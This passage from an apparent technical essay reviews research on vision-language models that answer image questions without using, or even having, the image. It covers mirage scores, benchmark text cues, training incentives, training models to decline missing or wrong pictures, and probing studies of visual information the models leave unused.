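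Many of the answers are correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures, and defined

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures × 100%.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 got 47.9 per cent right without the pictures (829 of 1,730) and 76.0 per cent right with them. Its mirage score, the first figure divided by the second, was 63 per cent. Each model's average mirage score over the six benchmarks was between 70 and 80 per cent. Some of this is luck, because the MMMU-Pro questions had four options and random guessing would get 25 per cent right, which would give a mirage score of 33 per cent. But GPT-5.1 got nearly twice as many right as it would have by guessing.

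The rest must come from the questions and from what the model already knows. The wording of some questions reveals the answer, and some questions may have been in the training data. Adding the benchmark's name to the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests the model had learned something about the benchmark.

To test how well a model could do with such clues alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, without any of the X-rays. The model has three billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and scored over 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. But it had practised on questions written in the same way as the test, and what it learned from them would be useless with a real patient.

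Benchmark designers often look for clues in the text of their questions by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left out the picture without saying so. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. They suggest that a model proceeding as if a picture were there uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. The evidence for this is indirect, as they acknowledge, since the extra instruction may simply have made the model more cautious. Either way, asking a model to guess underestimates how much it can get from the text.

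### What ordinary training rewards

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train these models. In training, a model receives a picture and a question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the question alone makes one of them 90 per cent likely, while the picture always settles the matter. A model that reads the picture perfectly pays nothing. Without the picture, the best policy is to give the likely answer a probability of 0.9. The average penalty in bits is then

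−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47.

So ignoring the picture costs only 0.47 bits per question. If the question had left the two answers equally likely, it would have cost a full bit. In general the cost is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where A is the answer, Q the question and V the picture. H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the picture adds once we know the question.

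Ahmed and colleagues measure separately how far a model's answers change with the picture. They call this the model's *grounding*:

G = average of KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ).

V and V′ are pictures drawn independently of each other from those that go with the question. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are the same. In the example, two random pictures have different right answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a G of about 0.18 × 6.50 = 1.17 bits and an average penalty of 0.01, while one that ignores the picture would have a G of zero and a penalty of 0.47.

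This is close to Lewis's requirement that different scenes cause different experiences, but G doesn't include his requirement that the experiences match the scenes. A model that swapped every yes and no would have the same G.

Training may fail to teach the model to use the picture, even though doing so would save 0.47 bits. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the language model has already learned a great deal from text before it is trained on pictures, so the text explains most answers early on and leaves a weak signal for learning from pictures. If they are right, models should neglect the picture most when the text reveals most about the answer. How much it reveals varies widely across the ten kinds of question in their tests, where having the picture raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

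The second part of their explanation is more convincing. Every ordinary training example comes with the right picture, so training never penalises anything the model does without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that, when the picture is missing, the model answers as it would for the pictures that usually accompany such a question. Medical images are often collected because they show something wrong. That could explain why Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases far more often than normal findings when Asadi and colleagues asked it to diagnose missing medical images.

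Even a model that read every picture perfectly could have this second problem. It could have a high G and still invent a picture when it had none, because G compares only pictures that suit the question.

### Training a model to decline

The remedy has two stages. The first trains the connector to distinguish the right picture for a question from wrong ones. The second shows the model each question four times: with the right picture, a black image, a wrong picture of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and a picture of a different kind. The model has to answer when it has the right picture and decline in the other three cases.

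Ahmed and colleagues tested different parts of the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model answered as if it had a suitable picture, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of suitable pictures it wrongly declined.

| Pictures used in the extra training | Black image | Wrong picture, same kind | Wrong picture, other kind | Right picture declined |
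|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right pictures only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right pictures and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Training only on right pictures raised the model's accuracy on those pictures from 49.0 to 56.2 per cent but also made mirages almost universal. A model can therefore improve at using pictures even as it becomes less reliable at detecting when it doesn't have a suitable one.

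The team then applied both stages to ten models, some more than once, for 15 training runs. The mirage rate on new questions fell in every run, from between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent to between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because the automatic judge reported more mirages than human annotators did. The second stage seems responsible for the improvement, since the first stage alone made mirages more common in nearly every run.

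However, the models also declined more pictures they could have used. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of right pictures that the model declined rose from 2.6 per cent to an average of 14.8 per cent, with a range of 3.5 to 25.0 per cent. In one run with InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9 per cent, but the model declined 44.3 per cent of the right pictures and its accuracy on right pictures fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong pictures of the same kind as the right ones. A model can reject a black image without using the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray it has to detect that the X-ray doesn't show what the question is about.

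### A right answer with no scene

A correct mirage resembles a veridical hallucination, but in Lewis's cases the scene has some effect on the person. In one case the landscape is bright enough to trip a light meter, which triggers the hallucination, and in another a wizard in the scene casts the spell that causes it. When nobody attaches a picture, no scene acts on the model, so Grice's causal condition fails and we don't need to ask how the answer would have varied with the scene.

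The model's correct answer is not merely luck, because the question carries information about the missing X-ray. Somebody wrote the question and its options after looking at the X-ray or a report on it, so a model that has learned how people write such questions can infer something about the X-ray from them. If the X-ray had been different, the writer might have asked something else, and the answer would have changed too. But the X-ray affects the answer only through the question, so swapping the X-ray while keeping the question leaves the answer the same. The model still presents its answer as if it were based on the image.

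That description makes a correct mirage misleading. GPT-5's answer "kidney" could be true of a slide in the questioner's drawer, but GPT-5 also described structures as if it had seen them. Asadi and colleagues found that such descriptions read just like models' descriptions of real pictures, so a careful account of the visual evidence doesn't show that a model used any.

A mirage can also occur when the picture is present. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues look for such cases by comparing a model's responses to the same question with and without its picture. They treat the comparison as a proxy, and Le Catt's idle censor shows why it can only be a proxy. The picture might produce the answer when it is present, even if the question alone would have produced the same answer. To tell whether the picture played a part, we have to examine the steps between the input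 and the answer.

### Information the answer doesn't use

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, did this by training linear probes at several stages and comparing their accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table gives the percentage correct for LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with seven billion parameters.

| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Written answer |
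|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting up to four objects | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 31.0 |
| Bird species | 90.0 | 85.0 | 18.0 |

The connector loses little, so most of the failure on dogs and birds occurs in the language model. But the probe had an advantage, because the researchers trained it on labelled pictures of each breed. Only 0.17 per cent of the examples used to tune an earlier LLaVA model concerned dog breeds. The language model may have learned plenty about Pomeranians from text without ever learning which vectors go with the word "Pomeranian". In Baker and colleagues' terms, information about the breed is in a format usable by the probe but not necessarily by the language model.

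Gideoni and colleagues think this kind of mismatch causes many failures. Two photographs had nearly identical captions, each describing a small bird on a branch. The captions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the photographs had a similarity of −0.06. If vision and language group things so differently, no linear connector can align them all. They also found that models whose two halves were better aligned had fewer failures, though this is a correlation.

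The written answers are sometimes better than the probes of the encoder, as they were when Chandhok and colleagues asked whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. The connections between the language model's layers may help determine the relation, or the encoder may represent it in a form that a linear probe on averaged vectors can't extract.

Veikherman and colleagues avoid some of the probe's advantage by using the language model's own vocabulary. To test whether a model has registered a red traffic light, they pass the vectors for that part of the picture through the layer that normally chooses words, and check whether "red" ranks above other colours. They do this with the vectors from every layer, and a simple classifier combines the rankings. They tested the method on questions about colour, material and shape that two seven-billion-parameter models had answered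 wrongly. The classifier found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

The classifier can also report evidence that isn't there, so more than 15.6 per cent of LLaVA's errors might really lack it. To allow for this, the team added noise to the object and recorded how often the classifier then found nothing. They took this as a cautious estimate of how often it finds nothing when there is nothing to find. The published result corresponds to a rate of about 69.3 per cent, so the share of errors without evidence is at most

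0.156 / 0.693 ≈ 0.225,

and at least 77.5 per cent of the errors had it. The same calculation gives at least 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

If the evidence was available but unused, helping the model use it should correct some errors. The team made the language model give more weight to the vectors from the relevant part of the picture. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the classifier had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. The difference supports the team's explanation, but about three quarters of the first group stayed wrong. In some of those cases, the model may have used the evidence but given more weight to something else.

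Editing a picture so that the correct answer changes can test this more directly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with a third leg added. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in six of the edited ones. Yet in about half the cases where the model gave the familiar number for an edited picture, a probe at a middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50 per cent.

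They then copied the state at the end of the question from a run with the edited picture into a run with the ordinary one. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log odds of the new count against the old one. Copying the state at an early layer had almost no effect. The average effect rose most at layer 27 of 36, from 0.067 to 0.223, and reached 0.301 at the output.

At the output, the copied state completely determines the model's answer, so 0.301 is also the whole effect of adding a leg. This multiplies the odds of "three" against "two" by e^0.301, or about 1.35, which is usually far too little to change the answer. The weak effect at early layers is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced the state at only one position. Later layers could still use the vectors from the ordinary picture, much as later layers of the Othello network partly restored an altered square.

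Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of a picture that mattered to the question. This left the next-word probabilities nearly unchanged in 40 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. On 83 such pictures, linear probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean versions with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, while the models' top answers changed only 2 to 11 per cent of the time. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. This overstates the case, because random guessing would be right half the time and would still produce a gap of about 40 points or more. An unchanged answer may also be correct, since a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. The third test is better evidence because it changes the correct answer.

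Sometimes a model recognises what is in a picture but fails to retrieve what it knows about it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recognised a pale tussock moth in a yes-or-no test but answered that the moth, which comes from Europe and Asia, was native to the East Coast of North America. To find out whether a model lacks such a fact or only fails to retrieve it from a picture, the researchers name the thing in the question and ask again. If a model that recognised the thing now answers correctly, it had the fact but didn't connect it to the picture.

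### Tracing the parts of a picture

Researchers can also trace which picture vectors affect the result. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a phrase. They recorded the score for a clean picture and for a noisy copy. Then they ran the noisy copy again with one vector restored to its clean value, and calculated

Γ = (restored score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score).

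A Γ of 1 means restoring one vector recovered the whole difference. The researchers compared each vector's Γ with how much its patch overlapped the object the phrase described. The correlation was only 0.062 across 100 pictures, and it was between −0.02 and 0.09 in several larger vision-language models.

Kumar S and colleagues conclude that influential vectors often lie outside the object. Several clearly do, because their patches don't overlap it at all. But the researchers measure overlap by dividing the shared area by the combined area, so a patch entirely inside an object twenty times its size scores only 0.05. For the phrase "the lady with the blue shirt", one vector had a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but its patch could still have been entirely within the part of the image showing the lady.

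Even a vector from a patch of background may carry information about the lady, because the encoder's layers mix information between patches. A vector's position in the sequence is a property of the vehicle, and what the vector represents could be elsewhere in the picture. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models failed to use information about the right object.

### When the picture makes a difference

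Some of Asadi and colleagues' results show that models do use pictures, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They removed from three benchmarks every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its picture. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained, the models scored between 67.1 and 72.8 per cent with the pictures, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All three models had answered these questions wrongly from the text alone, so most of their correct answers must have depended on the pictures.

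The result was very different on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, where GPT-5.1 got only 15.4 per cent of the remaining questions right. Guessing among five options would average 20 per cent. A score can fall below chance because removing the questions with helpful clues leaves a larger share with misleading ones, and a model that still follows the clues will do worse than one that guesses.

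Degrading the picture also shows that the models depend on it. When Veikherman and colleagues added increasing noise to the object in question, LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2 to 74.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues blurred whole pictures from twelve benchmarks until no outlines remained, and the average accuracy of their three models fell by 12.4 to 28.4 points. But 28.7 to 48.1 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every level of blur. On RePOPE, where the questions are whether a given object is in the picture, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3 per cent of those were correct.

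Models seem to depend more on the picture as a whole than on the relevant detail. In a sample of 200 questions, Zhang found that Qwen3-VL-8B's next-word probabilities barely changed 42 per cent of the time when only the relevant region was blurred, but only 6 per cent of the time when the whole picture was blurred. By Lewis's condition, such a model could come close to seeing that it has a picture of a kitchen while hardly seeing what is on the table.

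Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, devised a task in which familiar associations don't help. A short program draws rectangles and trapeziums at random positions and angles, and the model has to count each kind. The model receives either the drawing or the program, which lists the coordinates of every line in shuffled order. Either one contains enough information to work out the answer. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the drawing than with the program. With the program alone, they did no better than similar language models that had never learned to use pictures. Their advantage with the drawing must therefore have come from the picture vectors. An older LLaVA model with the same general design got 6 per cent right from the drawing and 7 per cent from the program.
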